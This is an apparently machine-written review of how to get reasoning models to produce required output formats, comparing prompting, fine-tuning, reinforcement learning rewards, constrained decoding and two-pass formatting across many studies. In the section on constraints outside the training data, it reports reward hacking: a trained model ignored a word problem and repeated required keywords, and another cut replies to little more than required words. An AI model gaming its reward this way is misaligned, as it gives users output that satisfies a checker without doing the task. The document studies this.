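Preet and colleagues asked for a JSON object containing the answer. They took the last such object in the reply, repaired it with a program if it was invalid, and prompted the model again if they still could not read it, up to three attempts in total. The self-analogical prompt makes a model write practice questions with answers in the same format, so the first object in the reply answered a practice question. Taking that object instead of the last changed the technique's measured accuracy by more than 30 points. A developer with a simpler parser could therefore see this prompt fail badly, even though it was the most accurate one for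 ordinary models.

Rudyk and colleagues asked models for a Python function in one code block and dropped 23 tasks because at least one reply contained no usable code. Ariel and colleagues asked for every answer inside a `\boxed{}` command and scored replies both with and without that requirement. One large Qwen model left out the box in 31,129 of 38,251 direct answers to grade-school problems, a serious format failure that the more lenient score would not show.

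On HumanEval, Wang and colleagues did count unreadable replies as wrong. The standard extraction program could not process nearly 40% of o1-mini's wrong answers to the plain prompt, compared with none of GPT-4o's. Since o1-mini failed only 6.1% of the 164 problems, that is about four replies. If the code in those replies was otherwise correct, fixing the format would have added about 2.4 points, as much as the best scaffold did.

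### The two jobs of an example

The best-known warning against examples comes from the first version of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper, released in January 2025. DeepSeek reported that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the model's performance and advised users to describe the problem and state the output format, without examples. It gave no figures and did not say whether the examples harmed the answers, the format or both.

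An example in a prompt can show how to solve a problem or how to format the output. In the homework program, the prompt might include a solved word problem to show how to turn a story into equations. It might also include a bare JSON object with the fields "reasoning" and "answer", to show that no greeting or code fence belongs around it. A reasoning model should not need the solved problem, but the developer still has to describe or show the format the program can read.

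Worked examples seem to no longer help even strong ordinary models reason. Ariel and colleagues cite Cheng and colleagues (2025), who found that adding such examples to a simple step-by-step request did not improve performance for models such as Qwen2.5.

The clearest evidence for the other job comes from Wang and colleagues' translation task. The testing program required a single function, but models translating Python into Java often wrapped it in a complete class, as Java programmers normally do. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o passed none of the tests and o1-mini passed 8.5%. Adding one example to the prompt raised these figures to 77.6% and 80.3%.

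The opposite direction works as a rough control. A Python function does not need a class around it, so the plain prompt already produced the expected form, and o1-mini scored 94.3% without an example and 95.4% with one. The example added only about one point here, compared with about 72 points where the model had to learn the form. o1-mini gained almost as much from the example as GPT-4o did. This comparison cannot rule out that a sentence asking for the function alone would have worked as well.

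Examples can improve the form of a reply without improving its content. When o1-mini wrote code comments, four examples cut its average reply from 93 to 52 tokens for Java and from 119 to 45 for Python. Human comments on the Java code average about 37 tokens, so the replies moved closer to the desired form. Their grades fell slightly, from 4.23 to 4.15 for Java and from 4.12 to 4.00 for Python.

Ariel and colleagues found a sharper conflict between format and accuracy. They asked 29 models to answer grade-school problems without showing any working. With this instruction alone, 43.7% of replies were longer than 16 tokens. Adding five example problems with only their answers cut that share to 4.0%, but accuracy fell by 5.67 points because the models stopped doing the working that had helped them. When the researchers forced short answers both with and without the examples, the examples raised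 accuracy by 2.87 points.

These models had no reasoning trace. A reasoning model can work through the problem in its trace and then give a short final answer, so it may avoid most of that loss, although the experiment did not test this. A developer who wants some working in the final answer should still include it in the examples, for instance in the "reasoning" field. Even a well-chosen example may correct the layout without removing the performance loss the format causes, which is one argument for two-pass formatting.

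### What OpenAI advises

OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for models such as o3 and o4-mini, reflects the same division. It recommends short, direct prompts and warns that "think step by step" may not help and can sometimes hinder. It advises developers to try a prompt without examples first and to add a few if the output has more complex requirements. The examples should match the instructions closely, since discrepancies may produce poor results. The guide draws on the experience of OpenAI and its customers and gives no compliance rates.

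Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, found the advice on examples surprising, since he considers them "the single most powerful prompting tip I know". However, OpenAI had recommended a similar order for language models in general, in a help article that tells developers to start without examples, then add some, and fine-tune only if neither works. For the format, the article suggests a template with labelled blanks, such as "Company names:" followed by a placeholder for a comma-separated list. Such a template is a natural choice for a reasoning model because it shows the form of the output without demonstrating how to solve anything.

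Default formats can also differ between model types. *Reasoning best practices* notes that, from the December 2024 version of o1 onwards, OpenAI's reasoning models avoid markdown when developers call them from a program. Developers who want markdown must put "Formatting re-enabled" on the first line of the instructions. A prompt written to suppress GPT-4o's code fences might therefore be unnecessary with these models, while one that relies on markdown headings could stop working.

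More recent guides still distinguish between describing a process and describing a result. The *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* says that older prompts often over-specify the process, which can make answers mechanical, and that developers should state the constraints and what the final answer should contain. OpenAI's notes on moving to that model suggest starting with the smallest prompt that works, then adjusting the output format against representative test cases. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a general guide from the same period, still recommends using examples to teach a task without fine-tuning. Its sample prompt sorts product reviews into positive, negative and neutral, and each example reply is a single word. A capable model needs little help classifying reviews, so the examples mainly show how short the reply should be.

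The same guide warns that even two versions of one model may respond differently to a prompt. It recommends that developers stay on a fixed version and run a set of tests whenever they switch to another. Prompts therefore need maintenance, though automatic prompt optimisation can do some of the rewriting.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* says that during long tasks, the model can carry shorthand from its reasoning into the final answer, where the reader may not understand it. The suggested prompt tells the model to write the final answer afresh for its reader, without copying the wording or style of its reasoning. The document gives no advice on few-shot examples or step-by-step requests.

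## The case for fine-tuning on the required format

A prompt leaves a model's weights unchanged, so the developer has to repeat the format instructions in every request and hope the model follows them. Advocates of fine-tuning argue that if training for reasoning weakened a model's habit of following such instructions, further training can restore it. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) accept that reasoning models show a trade-off between reasoning and instruction-following, but they report that reinforcement learning aimed at instruction-following greatly improved it without harming reasoning.

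Advocates also argue that a format learned in the weights becomes the model's default, so developers no longer need to ask for it. This could matter more for reasoning models than for ordinary ones. Fu and colleagues suspect that a long trace puts too much distance between the instruction and the answer, and a default does not depend on an instruction. The main studies do not test this idea because they kept the schema or constraints in the prompt when testing the trained models.

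### Learning from example replies

Suppose the homework program now expects five fields: the working, the answer as a number, its unit, the number of steps as a whole number, and a difficulty of "easy", "medium" or "hard". For supervised fine-tuning, one training example for a reasoning model could look like this:

| Part | Content | Trained on? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50. How many are left?", plus a description of the five fields | No |
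| Reasoning trace | "Six trays of 12 make 72 rolls. Selling 50 leaves 22. That took two steps, so it is easy.", then the marker that closes the trace | Yes |
| Final answer | `{"reasoning": "6 × 12 = 72, 72 − 50 = 22", "answer": 22, "unit": "rolls", "steps": 2, "difficulty": "easy"}`, then the marker that ends the reply | Yes |

The model reads the whole example, but the training software computes the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, only on the trace and the answer:

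$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the trace and the answer, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives each token after seeing everything before it. If the model gives the opening brace a probability of 0.9, the loss on that token is 0.11. If it favors opening a code fence and gives the brace 0.05, the loss is 3.00. The training signal is therefore strongest where the model's usual output differs from the example. The end marker also matters, because a model that learns to stop after the closing brace will not add an offer of further help.

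Reasoning traces are usually much longer than answers. If an example has a 900-token trace and a 100-token answer, 90% of the trained tokens are reasoning, so the model learns a way of reasoning as well as a format. Developers can exclude the trace from the loss and train only on the answer.

Developers who include reasoning in the fine-tuning data need a source of traces. Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025), in *Think Inside the JSON*, generated theirs from known answers. They wanted a model that could turn old manufacturing records into JSON, so they had Qwen models write filled-in JSON records and then rewrite each one as a rambling document with irrelevant remarks. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 received the document, the blank schema and the filled-in record, and explained step by step how the document led to the record. Because these traces justify a known answer, they probably contain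 few of the false starts found in ordinary reasoning.

Correct answers can also be hard to obtain. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, collected about 40,000 real JSON schemas, many of them long and deeply nested. Neither automatic JSON generators nor prompted language models produced enough valid examples for the complex schemas. The researchers turned to reinforcement learning partly because it needs only the schemas and a program to check the output.

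### Turning a checker into a reward

During reinforcement learning, software separates the final answer from the trace in each of a reasoning model's replies, and a checker scores the answer. The simplest reward, used in *ReFF* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), is +1 if the reply fits the format and −1 if it does not. The update then changes the probability of the whole reply, including the trace, which the checker did not score.

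A pass-or-fail reward works less well when a schema has many parts. Suppose the model gets each of the five homework fields right half the time, independently of the others. Only one reply in 32 will be fully valid, and 78% of groups of eight replies will contain no fully valid reply. The model learns nothing from those groups, because all their rewards are equal.

A graded reward can instead add points for each valid field. The table shows four replies to one problem, with advantages computed as in DeepSeek's method.

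| Reply | Valid fields | Pass-or-fail reward | Advantage | Graded reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | +1.00 |
| B | 3 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | +0.33 |
| C | 3 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | +0.33 |
| D | Not readable as JSON | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | −1.67 |

The graded reward teaches the model to avoid broken JSON and to write more replies like A, even though the homework program would still reject A.

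The model is unlikely to keep producing only four of the five fields once complete replies start to appear, because the advantage formula divides by the standard deviation. If one reply in eight scores 1.0 and the rest score 0.8, the complete reply has an advantage of 2.65, the same as if the others had scored 0.

Graded rewards vary in detail. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes one of the simplest, which gives the legal-reasoning models 1 for a complete answer, 0.5 for valid JSON with missing or mistyped fields, and 0 for anything else. Lu and colleagues base the reward on the share of correct tokens. If the JSON has a syntax error, their checker splits the text there, patches it and checks what remains.

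Lu and colleagues also compared a graded reward with a pass-or-fail one. After 10,000 training samples, the pass-or-fail reward had raised Llama-3.2-3B's share of valid outputs from 28.51% to 31.15%, and the graded reward had raised it to 35.59%. When they kept the pass-or-fail reward but had the model write short comments about the structure as it produced the JSON, the share reached 44.89%. Planning the output seems to have helped this model more than a finer reward did.

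Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *SEVA*, report a starker contrast. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary model, to check claims against a source and return a JSON object with evidence, reasoning steps, a verdict and a diagnosis of any error. A reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise brought no improvement in 350 training steps. A reward with five separately scored parts raised the share of outputs that were valid JSON from 72% to 100% and the verdicts' F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 64.9 to 69.0.

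Yuan and colleagues attribute the failure to groups in which nearly every reply scored 0, but by their own figures this is only part of the explanation. With their initial success rate of about 37%, only 2.5% of groups of eight would have no correct replies if every claim were equally hard. The claims probably varied in difficulty, so some groups may have been entirely correct and others entirely wrong. The five-part reward also covered the evidence and the reasoning steps, so it gave the model information that the verdict alone did not contain.

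A more detailed reward can also create loopholes. Half of the reward in Agarwal and colleagues' *Think Inside the JSON* depends on how many fields match the correct record, and half on whether the object is about the right size. Under this definition, an object of exactly the right size with every field wrong would earn 0.5. *Trace* (2026) avoids this by making format a minor part of the reward. Its visual-reasoning models can reason freely, and they earn 0.95 for a correct answer and 0.05 for ending with a valid JSON object.

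Training with a checker also improves only what the checker covers. The small format reward in Fu and colleagues' experiments checked only the trace markers. In the ablation tests of *RL-Struct* (2025), removing the reward for valid syntax led to more broken JSON, while removing the reward for structure led to missing fields.

### How much training improves compliance

Three studies allow a direct comparison of prompting, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same model. Lu and colleagues measured how often an output was valid under its schema. Yao and colleagues tested several formats, including captions with at most 42 characters per line and two lines per block. Qin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models*, averaged scores on seven instruction-following tests, including IFEval. Only their study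 includes reasoning models.

| Study | Model | Plain prompt (%) | Best other prompt (%) | SFT (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B (ordinary) | 36.45 | Not tested | 60.59 | 79.67 |
| Yao and colleagues, captions | Llama-3-8B (ordinary) | 21.6 | 33.0 | 38.2 | 99.8 |
| Qin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (ordinary) | 72.58 | 71.18 | 72.36 | 73.44 |
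| Qin and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (reasoning) | 39.03 | Not tested | 40.15 | 49.58 |
| Qin and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 65.73 | Not tested | 64.85 | 66.35 |

Reinforcement learning gave the best result in every row, though the margins varied widely. The gains are largest on narrow tasks that an untuned model handles badly. Lu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-4o, which produced valid output 61.06% of the time. Some of the model's advantage over the fine-tuned version may come from a shortage of good examples to imitate, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

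Only Yao and colleagues compared training with a serious attempt at prompting on a strict format. They repeatedly returned the checker's error message to the model and asked for a correction, with or without asking it to reason first. This barely improved Llama-3-8B's compliance unless it reasoned, and then its caption quality fell from 47.3 to 21.8 F1. GPT-3.5, a stronger model, benefited more from the messages. Without reasoning, its compliance rose from 45.8% to 62.5% and its quality rose slightly. A developer with a capable model may therefore need training less than the Llama figures suggest.

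Yao and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning improved different things. Supervised fine-tuning raised caption quality to 63.6 but left compliance at 38.2%. Reinforcement learning brought compliance close to 100%, but quality fell to 40.9. Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning gave 75.5% compliance and a quality of 61.6. Their pass-or-fail reward probably worked well because about a fifth of the captions already met the limits, which gave the model many successes to learn from.

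However, reinforcement learning can help less than imitating the outputs of stronger models. *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests models that turn images into structured data, reports this result for a 3-billion-parameter model. This may be because a weak model produces too few good outputs of its own to reinforce.

The results for reasoning models are mixed. Qin and colleagues trained reasoning models on about 13,000 complex instructions and a similar number of mathematics problems, and also trained them to some extent to imitate DeepSeek-R1's replies. The reward was 2 points for meeting every constraint, a fraction of a point for meeting some, and −2 for meeting none. IFEval scores rose from 36.04% to 57.67% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the table and from 60.81% to 71.35% for the 7-billion-parameter one. But the larger model lost 4.8 points on ComplexBench and 3.4 on FollowBench, so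 its average hardly moved. The training seems to have restored its compliance with simple, checkable constraints more than its ability to handle complicated instructions.

The improvement on IFEval may also be overstated. Qin and colleagues note that the untuned reasoning models' default outputs contain both the trace and the answer. If the checking programs read both, the scores before training were probably too low. The reasoning models also received only a plain prompt, so the study did not test whether examples or a repeated constraint would have achieved as much. The ordinary models received two other prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one splitting the reasoning and the answer into two calls. Both lowered every model's average.

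A further experiment by Qin and colleagues complicates the argument that training on instructions repairs the damage from training on mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on different mixtures of the two and tested it with step-by-step reasoning. Its average score rose from 68.28% to 72.12% after training on mathematics alone, but fell to 64.81% after training on complex instructions alone. The even mixture did best, at 73.44%. The model did not normally reason before answering, so training on mathematics may have taught it to reason usefully about any task, including a list of constraints.

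The method can also fail outright. The same recipe reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score from 67.01% to 4.06%, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it by only about two points.

Agarwal and colleagues combined the two methods in the opposite order from Yao and colleagues. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen base model with reinforcement learning on 20,000 examples, which taught it to write a trace, and then fine-tuned it on 10,000 more. On a data-extraction test of 6,500 documents, their model filled 62.4% of fields correctly on average, compared with 41.4% for the full DeepSeek-R1, which is more than 400 times its size, and 42.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Of its output, 0.3% was extraneous or malformed, compared with about 11% for the other two.

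This is a striking result for such a small model, but we can learn little from it about prompting. Agarwal and colleagues do not report scores for the base model with a good prompt, or for either stage of training on its own. They trained their model on documents made for this kind of task, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini were general-purpose models. Better prompts, with a few worked examples, might have closed part of the gap.

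### Constraints outside the training data

A developer with one fixed schema needs the model to learn only that schema. A company that releases a general-purpose model cannot predict what its users will ask for, so training on some constraints must also help the model follow others.

Training on a single format seems to transfer very little to others. When Yao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B only on caption limits, its compliance with those limits rose by 73 points, but its compliance with three other formats changed by less than 3. They repeated this with each of the other formats, and compliance with an untrained format never rose by more than 6.2 points.

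Training on more varied constraints does better. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) built IFBench to test models on types of constraint that are absent from IFEval, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. It has 300 prompts. For training, they wrote 29 other types, combined them with those from IFEval, and rewarded models for each constraint they met. The table shows IFBench scores before and after this training. Base models have no "before" score because they have no chat format until they are trained.

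| Model family | Instruction-tuned, before (%) | Instruction-tuned, after (%) | Base model trained to reason first, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 25.2 | 44.6 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.3 | 45.9 | 53.7 |
| OLMo 2 | 16.7 | 44.6 | 46.6 |

All three instruction-tuned models improved greatly on constraints they had never seen. The base models, which learned during the same training to reason before answering, did even better on IFBench but slightly worse on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps a model generalise to new constraints, but the comparison does not isolate reasoning because the starting models also differed.

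Models did better after training on more varied data. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints helped, even though IFBench prompts have at most two. It also helped when the constraints' values, such as the limit on the number of sentences, varied more in training than in the test.

Pyatkin and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on fixed pairs of good and bad replies. With the same starting model and prompts, reinforcement learning scored 89.65% on IFEval and DPO scored 79.67%. On IFBench, the scores were only 30.6% and 29.3%. Reinforcement learning's advantage was therefore mostly on the kinds of constraint in the training data.

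Some of the improvement also came with worse performance on the task itself. One trained model received a word problem about a flower shop and instructions to use certain keywords and highlight several sections. It ignored the problem and repeated the keywords in bold. This is known as reward hacking, in which a model maximises its reward in a way its designers did not intend. Adding a second reward for general quality raised the Llama-based model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of ordinary chat replies, from 21.3 to 31.6, which largely restored it. But the model's IFBench score fell to about 30%, erasing most of the gain on unseen constraints.

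*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), a successor to this work, found the same problem on a larger scale. Training Qwen2.5-7B on Pyatkin and colleagues' constraints for 180 steps raised its IFBench score from 27.0% to 43.0%, but it also cut the median reply from 114 words to 28.5, and some replies contained little more than the required words. The model also did slightly worse on two tests that judge content as well as form: ComplexBench and AdvancedIF, a set of prompts with detailed marking criteria (He, Li and colleagues, 2025).

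Goldstein and colleagues then tried a reward that mostly checks content. Their model had to write a document that met requirements for each section, some about what the section must cover and others about its form. This kept the replies from shrinking, and the scores on ComplexBench and AdvancedIF rose slightly. The score on the team's own test almost doubled, from 42.3% to 82.2%, but the IFBench score rose by only 0.8 points, so the training hardly transferred to unfamiliar constraints. This suggests that part of the earlier 16-point gain came from writing very short replies.

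They also trained Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on two versions of the task. In the first, each requirement applied to a particular section, and in the second, every requirement applied to the whole reply. Training on only the first version raised the score on the second from 60.4% to 80.5%, compared with 89.6% after training on both. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Training on only the second version raised the score on the first from 69.1% to 79.8%, compared with 91.9% after training on both. A reasoning model can therefore apply what it learns to a new arrangement of familiar constraints.

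Evidence that reasoning models also improve on unfamiliar constraints is weaker. Qin and colleagues tested their three reasoning models on IFBench and averaged the scores from four scoring methods. The largest model improved from 17.50% to 23.77%. The other two gained 2.5 and 1.4 points, equivalent to fewer than eight prompts each. Supervised fine-tuning helped all three reasoning models a little, but lowered the scores of the two larger ordinary models by 3 to 5 points.

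Developers of general-purpose models now use larger and more varied training sets. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a stage of instruction-following training that comes after reinforcement learning on coding, an order that would make sense for repairing damage from reasoning training. The stage uses 14,000 single-turn prompts with constraints that a Python program can check, plus conversations in which the model must keep to earlier instructions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar stage that uses both programs and model judges, and reports a gain of 24.7% on IFBench, which was kept out of the training data.

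## The case for formatting in a separate step

Prompting and fine-tuning both aim to make the model produce the right format while it is answering. Advocates of a separate step argue that formatting should come after the reasoning. The model first works out its answer with no required format, and then either a second call rewrites the answer or software constrains only the answer's tokens. If this works, the developer needs neither a clever prompt nor a retrained model.

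Fan calls the usual arrangement "premature serialization" because the interface makes the model write in the required format before it has finished reasoning. In the homework program, a model without a reasoning trace has to open a brace, name the "reasoning" field and do its arithmetic inside quotation marks. A reasoning model has less of this problem because its trace already comes before the answer.

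### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding blocks a token by setting its probability to zero, then scales up the probabilities of the allowed tokens so that they sum to 1:

$$p_C(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ is allowed}]}{Z_t}$$

Here $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $Z_t$ is the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens.

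Suppose a reasoning model has finished its trace and the correct output is `{"answer": 22}`. The model assigns probability 0.6 to starting with the opening brace and 0.4 to starting with prose. After the brace, only the number is uncertain, with probability 0.7 for 22 and 0.3 for 24. Without masking, the chance of a correct, valid reply is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Masking the prose raises the probability of the brace to 1 and the chance of a correct, valid reply to 0.70. It doesn't reduce the 0.3 probability of 24, because that wrong answer is also valid JSON.

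*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result that masking cannot lower the probability of the correct answer. Masking changes this probability from $p(y^*)$ to $p(y^*) / \prod_t Z_t$, and no $Z_t$ is greater than 1. The proof assumes that the correct answer fits the format and that the prompt and reasoning trace are the same with and without the mask.

The assumption about the trace is essential because the 0.7 depends on everything the model wrote before the number. Suppose the software applied the mask from the first token, so that the model had to open the brace without writing a trace, and its probability for 22 dropped to 0.3. The chance of a correct, valid reply would then be 0.30, lower than the 0.42 without masking. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that constraining the reasoning as well as the answer can either help or hurt.

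The result also depends on what counts as correct. In the proof, a right answer in the wrong format earns no credit. Suppose the prose replies in the first example would have contained the right number 90% of the time. A lenient scorer, who accepts the answer in any format, would mark 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 78% of the unmasked replies correct, but only 70% of the masked ones. Masking would therefore lower accuracy by 8 percentage points under lenient scoring, although it raises accuracy by 28 points under the proof's strict scoring.

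Another weakness of masking is that it looks only one token ahead. Suppose the "unit" field may hold only "rolls" or "trays", and the model gives 0.5 to each of the tokens "rolls" and "tray". After "rolls" it gives 0.9 to the closing quotation mark, but after "tray" it gives only 0.1 to the "s", because it favors a phrase the schema forbids. Without the mask, the model would write "rolls" nine times as often as "trays" (0.45 against 0.05), but with the mask it writes each half the time. Grammar-aligned decoding tries to correct this by keeping complete valid replies in their original proportions. Lee and colleagues point out that such work assumes the decoder causes most of the damage, and they set out to test this.

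### How much a format costs, and when

Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight and four commercial models, requiring output in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The reasoning tasks were 500 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles. They described the format in the prompt with a schema, examples or both, and ran each prompt with and without constrained decoding.

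Correct mathematics answers were meant to count in any format, but the program that extracted them repeatedly missed ones inside unfamiliar markup. This made the average drop in score from requiring a format appear to be 10.1 points. When a language model judged the answers instead, the drop was 6.6 points.

With reasoning traces switched off, accuracy was significantly lower with a required format than without one in 72 of the 144 combinations of open-weight model, task, format and decoder setting, and significantly higher in 4. Of the 72 losses, 40 were in mathematics, 26 in logic and 6 in science, though the science test was the smallest, so a difference there was the hardest to detect. The table averages the changes in accuracy over the three tasks and the available formats.

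| Model | Free-form accuracy (%) | Change with format requested | Change with format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
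| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

In five of the six open-weight models, most of the loss came from the format request rather than the decoder. The exception was OLMo 3.1 32B, whose losses were small. Lee and colleagues also compared identical prompts with and without the decoder in 72 combinations of open-weight model, task and format. They found a significant effect in 39 combinations, of which 36 showed it with the request alone and 3 only when the decoder was added. The request lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and the decoder lowered them by another 1.6. Enforcing the format raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not improve the answers.

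More detailed instructions did not close the gap. When asked for JSON, Qwen3-32B lost an average of 4.7 points across the three tasks with a schema in the prompt, 9.1 with examples and 6.8 with both. Every prompt included a schema, examples or both, so the study did not test a bare request for JSON.

The most likely reason for the loss is that the model writes out less of its reasoning. The formatted reply was shorter than the free-form one in 71% of about 110,000 pairs, and the median difference across all pairs was 162 tokens. When a model answered a question correctly in free form, it got the same question wrong under a format about a quarter of the time, and over 40% of the time where the format shortened or lengthened the reply the most. Some of these reversals would occur between any two runs because the models sampled their replies at random, but chance does not explain why reversals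 were more common where the length changed the most.

Among the commercial models, only the oldest, GPT-5-nano, lost accuracy when the prompt merely requested a format. Two of the others did better on the logic puzzles with a format, apparently because the template made them work through the clues in order. GPT-5.4-nano handled enforced JSON well, but it lost 59.4 points on mathematics with enforced XML because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained it for structured output only in JSON. They cannot tell whether the newer models generally keep their accuracy because of such training, broader training or scale.

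### Letting the model finish first

Lee and colleagues tried two ways of separating the reasoning from the format. In two-pass formatting, the first call contained only the question, and the second contained the question, the first answer and the format instructions. The other method used a single call with the model's reasoning trace switched on. The table shows the average change in mathematics accuracy compared with free-form answers from the same model with the same trace setting.

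| Model | One pass, no trace | Two passes, no trace | One pass with trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −7 | +2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −8 | −1 | +1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −5 | +3 | −2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −7 | +1 | 0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | −10 | 0 | −3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −6 | +1 | 0 |

Over all three tasks, a second pass significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. The trace had a larger average gain of 9.2 points but was riskier, improving accuracy in 43 comparisons and lowering it in 11.

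Part of the benefit of a second pass may come from improving the answer rather than formatting it. Qwen3-8B scored about 7 points above its free-form score on the science questions, and a second call that only copied the answer into JSON could not have added that much. The second prompt includes the question again, so the model can finish or correct a weak first answer. But the model can also lose a good answer in the second pass. When the prompt described LaTeX with a schema and no examples, Qwen3-8B's score on the logic puzzles fell 31.3 points with one pass and 36.3 with two.

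The results for the trace need similar care, because a model can lose less accuracy to formatting while becoming less accurate overall. On the logic puzzles, switching on OLMo 3 7B's trace reduced that loss from about 4 points to 1. But its free-form accuracy dropped from 69.3% to 51.7%, probably because many traces reached the limit of 8,192 tokens per reply. Its accuracy with a format also fell, from about 65% to 51%.

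A reasoning trace did not reduce the quality lost to formatting in writing tasks. Lee and colleagues asked for 500 pieces of writing in LaTeX, a markup language for typeset documents, and had GPT-5.2 grade them. Qwen3-32B's quality score fell by 6.8 points from 56.7% without a trace, and by 8.4 from 56.6% with one. A second pass kept the loss to 0.5 without a trace and 2.6 with one. The scores barely changed when the researchers stripped out the markup, so the loss was not simply due to the markup's effect on the grader. A model can do nearly all the work of a mathematics problem in the trace, leaving only a short answer to format. An essay is itself the final answer, so the model still has to compose it in LaTeX unless it can write in plain text first and format the text in a second pass.

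Two-pass formatting roughly doubles the number of tokens and adds a delay. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method with less overhead for models that run on the developer's own software. The model writes without a format constraint until it produces the token that would normally end its reply. The software intercepts that token and makes the model continue under the constraint, so a short JSON object follows the free text in the same call. In their tests, this added fewer than 15 tokens. The program that reads the reply has to skip the free text, which is easy if the software records where the object starts.

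### The request or the decoder?

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reaches the opposite conclusion from Lee and colleagues about where the loss comes from. Three models answered 200 grade-school word problems with their reasoning traces switched off. Each model answered in free form, then with the prompt requesting JSON, and then with a decoder also enforcing it. The figures are averages over five runs.

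| Model | Free-form (%) | JSON requested (%) | JSON enforced (%) | Cost of the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 | 25.3 |

Requesting JSON raised the scores of two models and lowered the third's by 3.4 points. Enforcing it with the decoder then lowered all three scores, with Llama losing a quarter of the test. Verma therefore advises developers to measure accuracy with and without enforcement on the model they plan to use, and to consider requesting JSON without enforcing it if that model proves fragile. The case against the decoder rests mainly on Llama, however, which is thin evidence for a general rule. Verma describes the gpt-oss figure as noisy, and both gpt-oss and Qwen3-8B still did better with enforced JSON than in free form.

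In Verma's first attempt, Qwen3-8B had a free-form accuracy of only 27.2%, because its reasoning trace was on and most replies hit the length limit before they reached an answer. Comparing that run with the others would have produced a spurious "format effect" of 27 points.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that earlier studies often changed the prompt or the expected output along with the decoder, and that the harm attributed to constrained decoding disappears when both stay fixed. In one test, six Qwen models had to join the last letters of four names. Each model reasoned in free text, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, turned the result into JSON with or without constrained decoding. Both versions started from the same reasoning, so any difference came from the second step. Constrained decoding raised accuracy for all six models, by 1.1 to 2.7 points.

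Some of these gains come from the constraint's other requirement, that the answer have exactly four letters, which rules out some wrong answers as well as malformed ones. Nguyen and colleagues call this a validity constraint. Across their experiments, it helped by up to 17.4 points, and more consistently than enforcing the format did. Few developers know that much about the answer in advance. The homework program could require a whole number, but that would not exclude 24.

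Their proof is more useful for this dispute than their experiments because it limits which accuracy losses can be attributed to the decoder. The same algebra applies to a complete reply, including any working inside the JSON. The mask cannot make a reply that fits the grammar less likely, so the share of replies that are both correct and valid cannot fall. If accuracy drops under an exact mask with an unchanged prompt, the lost answers must have come from replies that broke the format.

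That is a plausible explanation of Verma's result for Llama. When the prompt only requested JSON, the model may often have worked through the problem in prose before writing the object, which enforcing the format in the decoder would have prevented. This is a guess, because Verma does not print the prompts, the schema or the rule for extracting answers. It fits Lee and colleagues' results, in which 44% of the unenforced replies were invalid, but invalid replies still earned credit when the answer was right.

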